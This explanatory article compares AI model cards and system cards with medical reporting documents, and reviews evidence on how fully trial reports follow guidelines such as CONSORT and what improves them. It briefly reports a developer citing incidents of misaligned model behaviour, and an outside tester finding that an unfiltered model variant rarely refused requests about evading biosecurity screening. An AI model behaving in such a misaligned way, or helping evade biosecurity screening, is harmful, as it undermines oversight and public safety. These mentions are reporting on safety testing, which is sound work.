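# Do disclosure templates for AI models get followed, and do they inform anyone?

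## What are model cards and system cards, and why compare them with medical documents?

A model card is a short standard document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes its uses, data, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document that describes a model as released, including its safeguards and safety test results. Developers first published these documents voluntarily, but some laws now require similar disclosures for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them.

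Customers, regulators and researchers can rarely inspect a developer's training data or rerun its internal tests, so they depend heavily on what the developer chooses to write down. Relying on these documents is reasonable only if developers fill them in truthfully and somebody understands and acts on them. Medical researchers have studied the same problem with their field's standard documents for about thirty years.

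### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by Google researchers and presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one to two pages in nine sections. The proposal responded to a run of failures that came to light only after release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Companies buying these systems had no document where they could have learned this beforehand.

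| Section | What the developer enters | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Confirm the version, match known bugs to it, notice conflicts of interest |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Rule the model in or out for a particular job |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that may change performance | See which relevant conditions the developer tested and which it left out |
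| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Judge which kinds of error the developer tried hardest to avoid |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Judge whether the tests resemble the reader's own setting |
| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise a basic outline | Anticipate biases the model may have absorbed |
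| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors combined | Compare error rates between groups, such as older men and younger women |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | Weigh who might suffer harm, and how badly |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, further advice | Decide what to test before deployment |

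The seventh section, quantitative analyses, is central to the proposal. An average score can hide a model's poor performance for a small group, so Mitchell and colleagues asked for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Their first worked example is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole. The card recommends the model for light uses, such as finding cheerful photos in an album, and warns against using it to detect emotion.

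The second example is a card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. It compares the model's first version, which performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with the fifth, which treated identity terms more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card needs an update with each new release. The card also shows how much discretion the template left to developers from the beginning. Its training data field describes the data as proprietary and gives only a general account of the sources. The proposal expressly allows developers to do this, and to withhold proprietary training techniques from the model details section.

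Model cards were meant for engineers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and members of the public affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. Hugging Face, the company behind the largest public platform for sharing models, kept the aim of serving all these readers with one document in its 2022 *Model Card Guidebook*, but acknowledged that this is hard to achieve. It released the guidebook with a revised template, an annotated version explaining how to fill it in, and a tool for people who do not program.

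Model cards vary widely in format despite having a shared template. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and the documentation of five frontier models, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Some of these differences are harmless variations in wording, but they make it laborious to compare two models field by field, and allowing comparison was one of the main purposes of the original card.

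### From model to system

A model card describes a trained model. Customers usually use that model inside a product, with filters that block some requests and instructions that steer its answers. A system card covers the model, filters and instructions together.

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the difference clearly, because the two products have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. A buyer could not learn how the two differ from a card on the weights alone. Anthropic therefore tested Mythos 5.1 to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public will experience, and it states in each section which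 one it tested.

The document is also of another order of length. The executive summary alone takes up four pages, at least twice what Mitchell and colleagues allowed for a whole card, and the table of contents runs to page 210. After a short introduction come seven areas of evaluation:

- catastrophic risks under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for the gravest dangers (about 30 pages)
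- cybersecurity (14 pages)
- responses to harmful requests, including child safety, mental health and political bias (18 pages)
- the safety of the model when it acts as an agent, for instance by operating a computer (13 pages)
- alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends (49 pages)
- the possible welfare of the model itself (27 pages)
- capabilities, from programming to organic chemistry (40 pages)

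The emphasis has moved far from the 2018 template, which centred on differences in performance between groups of people. Those differences now share a few pages on bias and integrity with election questions. One paragraph covers the sources of the training data. Most of the rest supports a judgement about whether the model is safe enough to release. Anthropic judges, for example, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. Much of this would be irrelevant to a hospital or bank choosing software, though it might be relevant to a regulator.

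System cards have no common template. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers some of the same topics under its own headings, including AI self-improvement and threat modelling, and follows the categories of OpenAI's risk framework.

A transparency report is a document that developers must publish by law when they release a covered model. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, lets them put the required information in a model card or system card.

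### The two medical comparisons

When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they likened them to TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for medical studies of prediction models. (A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a given kind of research paper must state.) They also pointed to the 1998 decision by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require trial results by age, race and gender. Two medical documents are especially useful for comparison here because they differ in who checks them.

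In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient receives. The researchers who run the trial also write the report, and since 1996 they have had a reporting guideline called CONSORT. Its checklist includes how they generated the random sequence and how many patients dropped out. Many journals ask authors to submit the completed checklist with a page number for each item. An editor may then compare it with the manuscript, or file it without checking.

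In the United States, a drug label is the full prescribing information for a medicine, not the sticker on the bottle. The manufacturer drafts it using the regulator's template, which has fixed headings for approved uses, dosage, warnings and side effects. The regulator's reviewers, who have the trial data, ask for changes and approve the final wording. The manufacturer cannot sell the drug without that approval.

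| Document | Who sets the template | Who writes it | Who checks it before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Researchers and platforms suggest one | The developer | Nobody has to |
| System card | Each developer for itself | The developer | The developer, with outside testers on some topics |
| Transparency report in California | The legislature | The developer | Nobody has to |
| Trial report | The CONSORT group | The researchers | Peer reviewers, though perhaps not against the checklist |
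| Drug label | The regulator | The manufacturer | The regulator, which approves the text |

AI documents are closer to the trial report than to the drug label. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term. They wanted third-party audits as well. California law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but its section on transparency reports does not require an official to approve the text.

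Outside testers fill part of the gap. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house and used external evaluators for some. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example of outside testing. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It found that an early variant, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. This check had a real effect, and in one respect it went further than a journal's reviewers usually can, because SecureBio tested the product itself. But it covered only one category of risk, whereas a drug regulator's reviewers go through the whole label.

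### Five links between a document and a decision

Suppose the operator of an online forum wants to let the toxicity classifier delete comments with no human involved. The model's card states that the developer did not intend it for fully automated moderation. For that sentence to protect anyone, five things have to happen:

1. The developer publishes the document.
2. The developer fills in the relevant field. Completeness is the share of the items a template asks for that the document adequately reports.
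3. The content is accurate, meaning true.
4. The reader understands it. Comprehension means that a reader can answer questions correctly from the document.
5. A decision draws on it. Use, in this sense, means a purchase, a deployment or an enforcement action.

An invented calculation shows why it matters to keep the links apart. Let each one hold 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then

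0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Perfecting a single link, say by making publication universal, raises the total only to 24%. For the whole chain to hold half the time, each link would have to hold about 87% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, and real links are not independent. A developer that fills in every field may also be more likely to report truthfully. Failures would then cluster in the same documents, and the whole chain would hold more than 17% of the time. If all five links always held or failed together, it would hold 70% of the time. Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A 200-page document may be more complete than a two-page one but much harder to understand. Multiplying the percentages gives an exact result only if each one is measured among cases where the earlier links held, for example the share of readers who understand a card that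 is published, complete and accurate. Few studies measure anything so specific, and most look at only one link.

The chain also leaves out a benefit. A developer that has to report error rates by group must first measure them, and may fix what it finds before anybody reads the card. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that writing cards routinely could help teams like the one behind the toxicity classifier catch biases earlier.

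### Where the medical comparison is weak

An AI model can change after its model card or system card is published. A clinical trial is over when researchers report it. They may correct the paper later, but the patients they treated and the results they observed stay the same. A drug label can change after approval, but usually because doctors have learned more about the drug, not because its composition has changed.

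OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and the card's change log records revisions on three dates that month. On 22 September OpenAI replaced the card's figures for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The same day it added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on a new agent product. On 7 October it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to those two models. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days, including figures that carried the wrong model's name.

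Documentation can also appear after the product has changed. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress, but didn't publish the test results until 27 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI did at least revise the record and date the revision. Mamirov and colleagues found that major updates to models rarely lead to any change in the documentation. Whether a card is accurate therefore depends on the date and the model version, a problem that seldom arises with trial reports.

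The comparison is also weak because most AI models, other than software that counts as a medical device, need no regulator's approval before sale. California requires a transparency report before or at deployment, but the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve it. By contrast, an expert agency has already corrected the drug labels that researchers study, and it had the power to keep the drugs off the market. If patients or doctors misread even those labels, AI developers have little reason to expect better from documents that nobody had to approve. Good comprehension of drug labels may be due to the agency's review as much as to the template, so it may not carry over to documents that only the developer has written and checked.

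## How closely do medical researchers follow reporting guidelines?

Medical researchers face only light checks on whether their trial reports follow CONSORT, a reporting guideline. Even in recent years, they have left out about four in ten of the items it requires.

That figure comes from *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025), the largest measurement so far. The study used a language model to check 21,041 trial reports published between 1966 and 2024. Earlier studies mostly relied on people reading small samples from a single field.

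The team found 53,137 open-access reports of human trials in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and obtained the full text of 21,041. They gave each article to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini once for every checklist item. Each time, the model explained its reasoning, decided whether the article met the item, and rated its confidence. This produced about 887,000 decisions, of which the team kept only those marked as high confidence, about nine in ten, because the others had proved unreliable in testing.

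On 50 trial reports that already had labels for each item, the model's decisions were right 81% of the time, and its high-confidence decisions were right 92% of the time. Four of the researchers then checked 2,210 of its decisions on 70 articles from the main collection and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. A typical mistake was to mark an item as missing when there was nothing to report, for instance when a trial's methods had never changed. The team dropped the four items most affected by this.

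On the 50 labelled reports, 97% of the items the model marked as present were there, but it missed 23% of the items that had been reported. The confidence filter reduced this problem but did not remove it, so the published rates are more likely to be too low than too high. However, the four reviewers judged the model's answers instead of scoring the papers from scratch, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

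The average report contained 27% of the items before 1990, 34% in the 1990s and 57% in 2010–2024. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the last step as a relative increase of 26.7%, which implies about 45% for the 2000s. The gains coincide with the publication of CONSORT in 1996 and its revisions in 2001 and 2010, but the trend cannot show that CONSORT caused them. Trial registration and online appendices also spread during those decades, and either could have led authors to report more. The earliest reports were also scored against a checklist that did not exist when they were written. The next section covers experiments, which can better isolate a guideline's effect.

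Reporting also varied between fields, from 35% of items in pharmacology to 63% in urology and nephrology. FDA oversight of a product evidently does not improve the journal articles about it. Trials of FDA-regulated products did slightly worse than other trials, at 61% against 67%, though the team considered the difference too small to matter in practice.

### The items that go missing

An average completeness score gives every item equal weight, but the items authors most often leave out are among those readers need most.

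| Item | Share of reports that include it | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific background | 96% | Why the researchers ran the trial |
| Objectives and hypotheses | 89% | What question they asked |
| Allocation concealment | 16% | Whether staff could influence who got which treatment |
| Randomisation procedure | 7.5% | Whether chance really decided the groups |
| Access to the protocol | 2% | Whether the researchers kept to their original plan |
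| External validity | 1.6% | Whether the result applies to other patients |

Allocation concealment means that nobody enrolling patients can know which treatment comes next. Suppose a doctor is recruiting for a trial of a heart drug and the random list is pinned to the office wall. If she sees that the next patient will get the placebo, she might ask a promising patient to come back tomorrow and enrol a frailer one instead. The list is still random, but the patients on the drug start out healthier, so the drug will look better than it is. A common safeguard is a central office that reveals the treatment only after the patient has joined. If the report doesn't describe any safeguard, a reader can't tell whether doctors chose patients this way.

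The protocol is the plan that researchers write before a trial begins. If they planned to judge a drug by deaths, found no difference, and then built the paper around a fall in hospital visits, a reader with the protocol can spot the switch. Other readers may think the trial was a straightforward success. A thorough account of the scientific background would not reveal the switch.

An omission from the report does not prove a flaw in the trial. Researchers may have concealed the allocation carefully without mentioning it, or described it in a separate protocol paper or registry entry, which the model did not read. The figures in the table also cover all years, including those before CONSORT existed, so current practice is probably better. But the model found a description of allocation concealment in 3,392 reports, and even if all of them were among the 10,447 reports from 2010–2024, the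 rate for that period would be only 32%.

The sample of open-access papers may also not be typical of all trial reports. The team measured whether information was present, not whether it was clear or true, so a false statement that allocation was concealed would count the same as a true one.

### How far the score depends on the scorer

Different language models can give the same papers very different scores. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) gave three models the same instructions and the same 20 trial reports, all from immunology journals that required authors to follow CONSORT. For each report, the models scored 37 points as fully met, partly met or not met.

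| Model | Average score | Papers scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 of 20 |

The 26-point gap between the models that gave the highest and lowest scores is almost as large as the improvement that Srinivasan and colleagues measured over half a century. A journal that screened submissions with one of these models would accept papers that another model would send back. The comparison shows that a completeness score means little unless readers know who or what produced it, but it can't show which model was most accurate, because nobody scored the 20 trials by hand.

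The models agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper gave its background and objectives. They disagreed most on items that call for judgement, such as why a trial stopped or how many patients dropped out. Tsybulnik and colleagues think the models may differ in how strictly they treat a partial answer, not in their ability to find the passage. The models also disagreed on external validity (also called generalisability), where the highest and lowest average scores were 48 percentage points apart. The larger study's 1.6% for external validity is therefore much less reliable than the 96% for scientific background, because it could partly reflect what GPT-4o-mini counted as a discussion of external validity.

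People disagree over these items too. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. In an earlier study cited by Tsybulnik and colleagues, two trained reviewers agreed completely on whether papers stated their inclusion criteria, but reached a kappa of only 0.53 on allocation concealment. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 across all items.

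Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested six models on 41 trials of medical AI that another team had already scored. The best model matched the published ratings 86.5% of the time and the worst 62%. When Luo and colleagues rescored the trials, their agreement with the first team had a kappa of 0.65, and the best model matched only 82% of the new ratings. Some of the models' apparent error therefore reflects disagreement between human raters.

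For the 21,041 reports, this makes the trend more reliable than the level. One model scored every paper, so its strictness should affect all periods in roughly the same way, unless older papers are harder for it to read. The true level for recent reports could easily be well above or below 57%. Smaller reviews cited by Tsybulnik and colleagues give somewhat higher figures, with 67% for trial abstracts in five leading journals and between 60% and 70% for heart failure trials over two decades. None of these results is close to complete reporting, and even the most lenient of the three models scored only a quarter of its papers at 90% or above.

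### Guidelines for studies of medical AI

CONSORT-AI, an extension published in 2020, adds items for trials of treatments that involve AI. Authors must state which version of the system they used, how they handled poor-quality input, what errors the system made and whether others can obtain it. A developer would put much of the same information in a model card, so reports of these trials are similar to AI documentation.

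Reports of AI trials, like those of ordinary trials, follow some checklist items less consistently than others, even when average adherence is high. An earlier review of 65 AI trials found that the median report met 90% of the checklist. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) put the figure at 65% and found consistent gaps in the description of input data, the analysis of errors, and access to the system or its code.

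Trials of generative AI have the same gaps. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, reviewed 74 reports published between 2022 and April 2026, nearly all of them on language models. Most authors explained what the system produced. Far fewer gave the details that someone would need to repeat the trial or judge its risks:

- 42% fully reported whether and how others could access the system or its code
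- 37% fully reported an analysis of performance errors, or explained why they had not done one
- 23% fully reported the version of the system
- 4% fully reported what input data qualified for the trial
- none fully reported how they dealt with poor-quality or missing input

Ko and colleagues used a demanding standard, which partly explains why their figures are lower than the earlier 90%. They broke each item into closed questions and counted it as reported only if the paper answered every question that applied. For the version item, authors had to name the model, say whether earlier supporting studies had used the same version, and say whether it changed during the trial. This approach seems to have made scoring more consistent, since the two reviewers' agreement reached a kappa of 0.81. Some figures are also low because the items were written for older kinds of AI and fit chatbots poorly.

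Developers keep changing their models, so hospital staff who read that a chatbot gave safe advice need to know exactly which version the researchers tested. Three quarters of the reports lacked some or all of this information.

Only nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. Those nine did better on data sharing and on describing how people worked with the system, but they had the same large technical gaps as the rest. Nine reports are too few to show much about the guideline's effect, and researchers who cite it may be more careful anyway.

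TRIPOD, the guideline for prediction models, has a similar record. Its newer version, TRIPOD+AI, covers machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) looked at 28 studies of AI for sexual health in cancer patients and found average adherence of 60%. Every study gave its background and objectives, but only 14% covered model updating.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reviewers could find a figure for discrimination, which measures how well a model ranks patients who die above those who survive, in 64 of the studies. Only 38 reported calibration, which measures whether predicted risks match actual death rates. For example, about 20% of patients given a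 20% risk of death should die. A doctor deciding whether a patient's risk is high enough to justify a harsh treatment needs calibration, because a model can rank patients perfectly while predicting twice the true risk for each of them.

Machine-learning researchers may be worse than traditional statisticians at describing their data. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) examined studies that predicted how COVID-19 patients would fare. It found that 23% of the machine-learning studies adequately described the source of their data, compared with 90% of the others. The true gap is uncertain because the samples were small and the checklists were not identical: the machine-learning studies were scored against TRIPOD+AI, and the others against the original TRIPOD. The machine-learning studies were better at reporting how they selected and prepared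 the variables, with 50% doing so adequately compared with 6.5% of the others. No study of either kind justified its sample size.

### A duty set by law

A journal's checklist is a professional norm, and authors who ignore it rarely face serious consequences. For trial results, the United States goes further. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. It covers most trials of drugs and devices regulated by the FDA, but not the earliest phase of drug testing. Detailed rules did not settle which trials the law covered until 2017, and the first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

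DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and either on time or late for 64%. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals. The sponsors with the most registered trials had odds about 12 times those of the smallest sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% reported on time. This pattern suggests that many sponsors miss the deadline because they lack staff who know the rules, not because they have something to hide. In 2026, however, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. DeVito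 and colleagues' data partly support him, because once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

The latest official figure is only a little better. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the registry, compared with 36% in 2019. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined. The FDA also counted late results as posted. Delay remains common even for successful drugs. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026), Kaplan examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average.

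DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement was a likely reason for poor compliance. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial, but it first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, and then the sponsor has 30 days to correct the problem. By April 2026 the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026). In July 2026 the FDA's public table of these cases, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, still listed eight formal notices and no fines.

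This is partly the FDA's choice. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to publish its preliminary notices and start imposing fines. The FDA agreed to publish the notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). It has since become more active in other ways. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

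When sponsors do post results, the entries are generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than the journal articles on the same trials, according to earlier research cited by DeVito and colleagues. It may help that sponsors enter results in set tables instead of free prose, and that staff at the National Library of Medicine review each entry. Journal articles often lack important details. The journals would therefore look better than the registry if we counted published documents, but could look worse if we counted completed fields.

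Even a weakly enforced legal duty to report results may increase reporting. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 842 completed AI studies, many of them outside the law's scope, and found that only 5.6% had results on the registry. These studies differ from drug trials in many ways, including how often they are purely observational, so the law can't explain the whole difference in reporting.

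## Does asking, reminding or checking make medical reports more complete?

Asking researchers to follow a reporting guideline makes little difference by itself. Reports seem to improve more when an expert reads the manuscript and asks the authors for specific missing details, but only a few small trials have tested this.

*Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (Blanco, Altman and colleagues, 2019) lists 31 ways to make reports more complete, from lessons for students to checks after publication. Researchers had evaluated 11 of them, in 90 studies, but only four of those studies were randomised. The rest were observational and are hard to interpret, because a journal that adopts a guideline may also have more staff or more experienced authors than one that doesn't. Randomising manuscripts avoids this problem, because the groups should then be alike in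 other respects.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2012. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review included 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trial reports. It mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, on 27 measures of completeness.

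Reports in endorsing journals were more likely to cover 25 of the 27 items, and five of these differences were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce. Trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment, which stops staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. If 25 in every 100 reports in other journals described it, about 45 in 100 would do so in endorsing journals. The ratio was about 1.6 for each of two other items, how the researchers generated the random sequence and how they chose the sample size.

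These would be large benefits if endorsement caused them, but none of the evaluations was randomised. Experienced teams with their own statisticians may prefer journals that endorse CONSORT, and would probably write fuller reports anyway. It is also unclear what the endorsing journals did. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser if it published a supportive editorial, mentioned CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist. They could not find out whether editors then checked the papers. Three of the five reviewers disclosed that they lead the group that produces CONSORT. The review concluded only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting.

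The evidence for endorsing other guidelines is even weaker. A review of nine reporting guidelines reached no clear conclusion about whether endorsement helped, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*.

### Requiring a checklist

A journal can go further and make authors submit a completed checklist. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested this at PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, using the ARRIVE guideline for animal experiments. In 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts, half of them to the journal's normal process. For the other half, the journal told authors their manuscript could not advance until they sent a checklist showing the page where they reported each item.

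Although the journal required a checklist, it let manuscripts proceed without one if authors ignored two requests, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. Even so, of the 332 papers in the checklist group that the journal accepted, 301 had come with a checklist.

Trained assessors who did not know which group each paper was in then scored all 672 accepted papers on 38 subitems. No paper in either group met every subitem that applied to it. This was a very strict test, since a single missing detail was enough to fail, but less strict measures also gave poor results. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant subitems in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group.

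Only one subitem clearly improved. In the checklist group, 74.1% of papers described how the animals were kept, including their food and lighting, compared with 52.1% in the other group. Readers need other items more when deciding whether to trust a result. One is whether the people measuring the outcomes knew which animals had received the treatment, which only 19% of papers in each group reported. More papers in the checklist group mentioned random assignment (42% against 29%), but this came from an analysis that the team had not planned in advance.

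The trial could have missed modest gains, because the team had designed it to detect changes as large as a rise from 30% to 50% on a single subitem. Manuscripts in the checklist group also spent longer in the editorial office before reaching an academic editor, a median of nine days compared with six for the others.

Some observational evidence is more favourable to checklists. Hair and colleagues cite studies of ten Nature journals that began requiring a checklist when authors first revised their papers. Reporting improved more at these journals than at comparison journals. Authors may take a checklist more seriously when they are close to publication, but the journals were not randomised, so something else could explain the difference.

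### Online tools and writing templates

Perhaps authors are willing to follow the guidelines but find them too awkward to use. CONSORT has extensions for particular kinds of trial, such as those that randomise whole clinics instead of individual patients, so some authors need to combine several checklists. They can describe their trial to WebCONSORT, an online tool, which produces a single customised list.

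In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) tested the tool with 46 journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines but did not require a checklist. Editors asked authors who were revising their papers to visit a website, which gave some of them the full tool and others only a program for drawing a flow diagram of the patients. In the revised papers, authors with the full tool reported 51% of the selected items and the others 47%, a difference that chance could explain.

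The trial was smaller than planned because many people used the site incorrectly. The researchers randomised 324 manuscripts but excluded 127, mostly because they were not reports of randomised trials, even though editors had instructions to refer only such reports. For nearly a quarter of the remaining 197, authors picked an extension that did not apply or missed one that did.

A tool may also be less useful if the paper is already written. In an earlier trial of a writing aid called COBWEB, students drafted sections of a trial report in text boxes that each covered particular CONSORT items. Their drafts were more complete, but they were working from somebody else's published protocol in an organised writing session.

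Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, ran a similar test with researchers writing up their own studies. Half the researchers got a Word template with the guideline's items under the relevant headings, and the other half got a recommendation of which guideline to use. The template group fully reported 57% of items and the other group 50%.

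That difference could easily be due to chance, because the analysis included only 37 papers. The team had randomised 130 researchers and offered each a free expert review of their manuscript, but most never sent one in. Those who did may have been unusually diligent, so the trial is weak evidence of how an average author would use a template. Better evidence may come from *The PRISMATIC project*, a research programme on reporting in systematic reviews, which includes a plan to randomise authors to a customised template or a blank form with links to the guidelines.

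### Reminding peer reviewers

Journals already send most manuscripts to outside experts, so asking them to look for missing items too would take little extra effort. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials of this idea. Reviewers in the intervention groups received an extra email that listed and briefly explained ten important items that authors often leave out. The email asked reviewers to check for these items and request any that were missing.

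The first trial covered 243 published trial reports at seven journals. Papers whose reviewers got the email adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% for the other papers. The second trial covered 178 published trial protocols at BMJ Open, where the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The protocols failed to adequately report more than half of the items, so they had room to improve.

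Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who are busy and unpaid, may not want another task. Reviewers also tend to specialize in the same field as the authors and may know no more about reporting guidelines than they do. The published results do not include an analysis of the reviewers' comments, so reviewers may have asked for the missing details and authors may have ignored the requests.

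An older trial suggests that a lack of expertise is part of the problem. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues analysed 115 papers at Medicina Clínica, a Spanish medical journal. They tested sending the usual reviewers a reporting guideline and adding a reviewer with statistical training, randomising papers to get either change, both or neither.

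Each paper's quality was scored on a scale from 36 to 180. Sending the guideline raised the score by 0.9 points, which could be chance, while adding the statistical reviewer raised it by 5.5 points, which was clearly more than chance. Even the larger gain was small, since moving one of the scale's 36 items from the worst mark to the best would add four points.

### An expert who asks for what is missing

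The most promising result comes from a trial at BMJ Open, which already required authors to submit a CONSORT checklist. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) randomised 24 manuscripts. Half went through ordinary peer review only. The other half also went to a doctoral student who had spent two years working on reporting guidelines. He used the authors' checklist to find where they claimed to have reported each of eight core items, and checked whether the information was there.

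He then wrote a list of requests for the authors. For example, if a paper called its trial "double-blind" without explanation, he asked them to state exactly who did not know which treatment the patients received, and gave them an example sentence. The editor sent these requests with the peer reviews.

Authors revised nine papers in this group. Six ended up with all eight items, and two others improved. In the comparison group, only three of the nine revised papers improved, by one or two items each. After adjusting for the papers' original quality, the researchers estimated that the check added 1.43 items out of eight. Allocation concealment, which most trial reports omit, was among the items that improved most.

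The estimate depends partly on how the researchers treated six manuscripts, three in each group, that editors rejected after peer review. Nobody revised these papers for the journal, so they had no final score. The researchers gave each one a final score of eight minus its original score, so a paper that started with two items received a six. They reasoned that rejecting a badly reported paper is a kind of editorial success. That may be a fair way to judge the journal's work, but it doesn't measure how well anyone revised a paper.

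| How the analysis treats the six rejected papers | Estimated gain out of eight items |
|---|---|
| Eight minus the original score | 1.43 |
| Leaves them out | 1.75 |
| Assumes the result most favourable to checking | 2.62 |
| Assumes the result least favourable to checking | 0.03 |

The scenario in the last row is very unlikely because it assumes that the three rejected papers in the comparison group would have reached a perfect score, and none of the nine that authors revised improved to that level. Leaving out the rejected papers makes the result easier to interpret and gives a somewhat larger effect.

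A more serious limitation is that the trial involved one journal, one checker and 24 papers, so the result could depend heavily on this student's skill. He also worked on the same eight items that the assessors later scored, and the trial did not measure whether reporting of the other checklist items improved.

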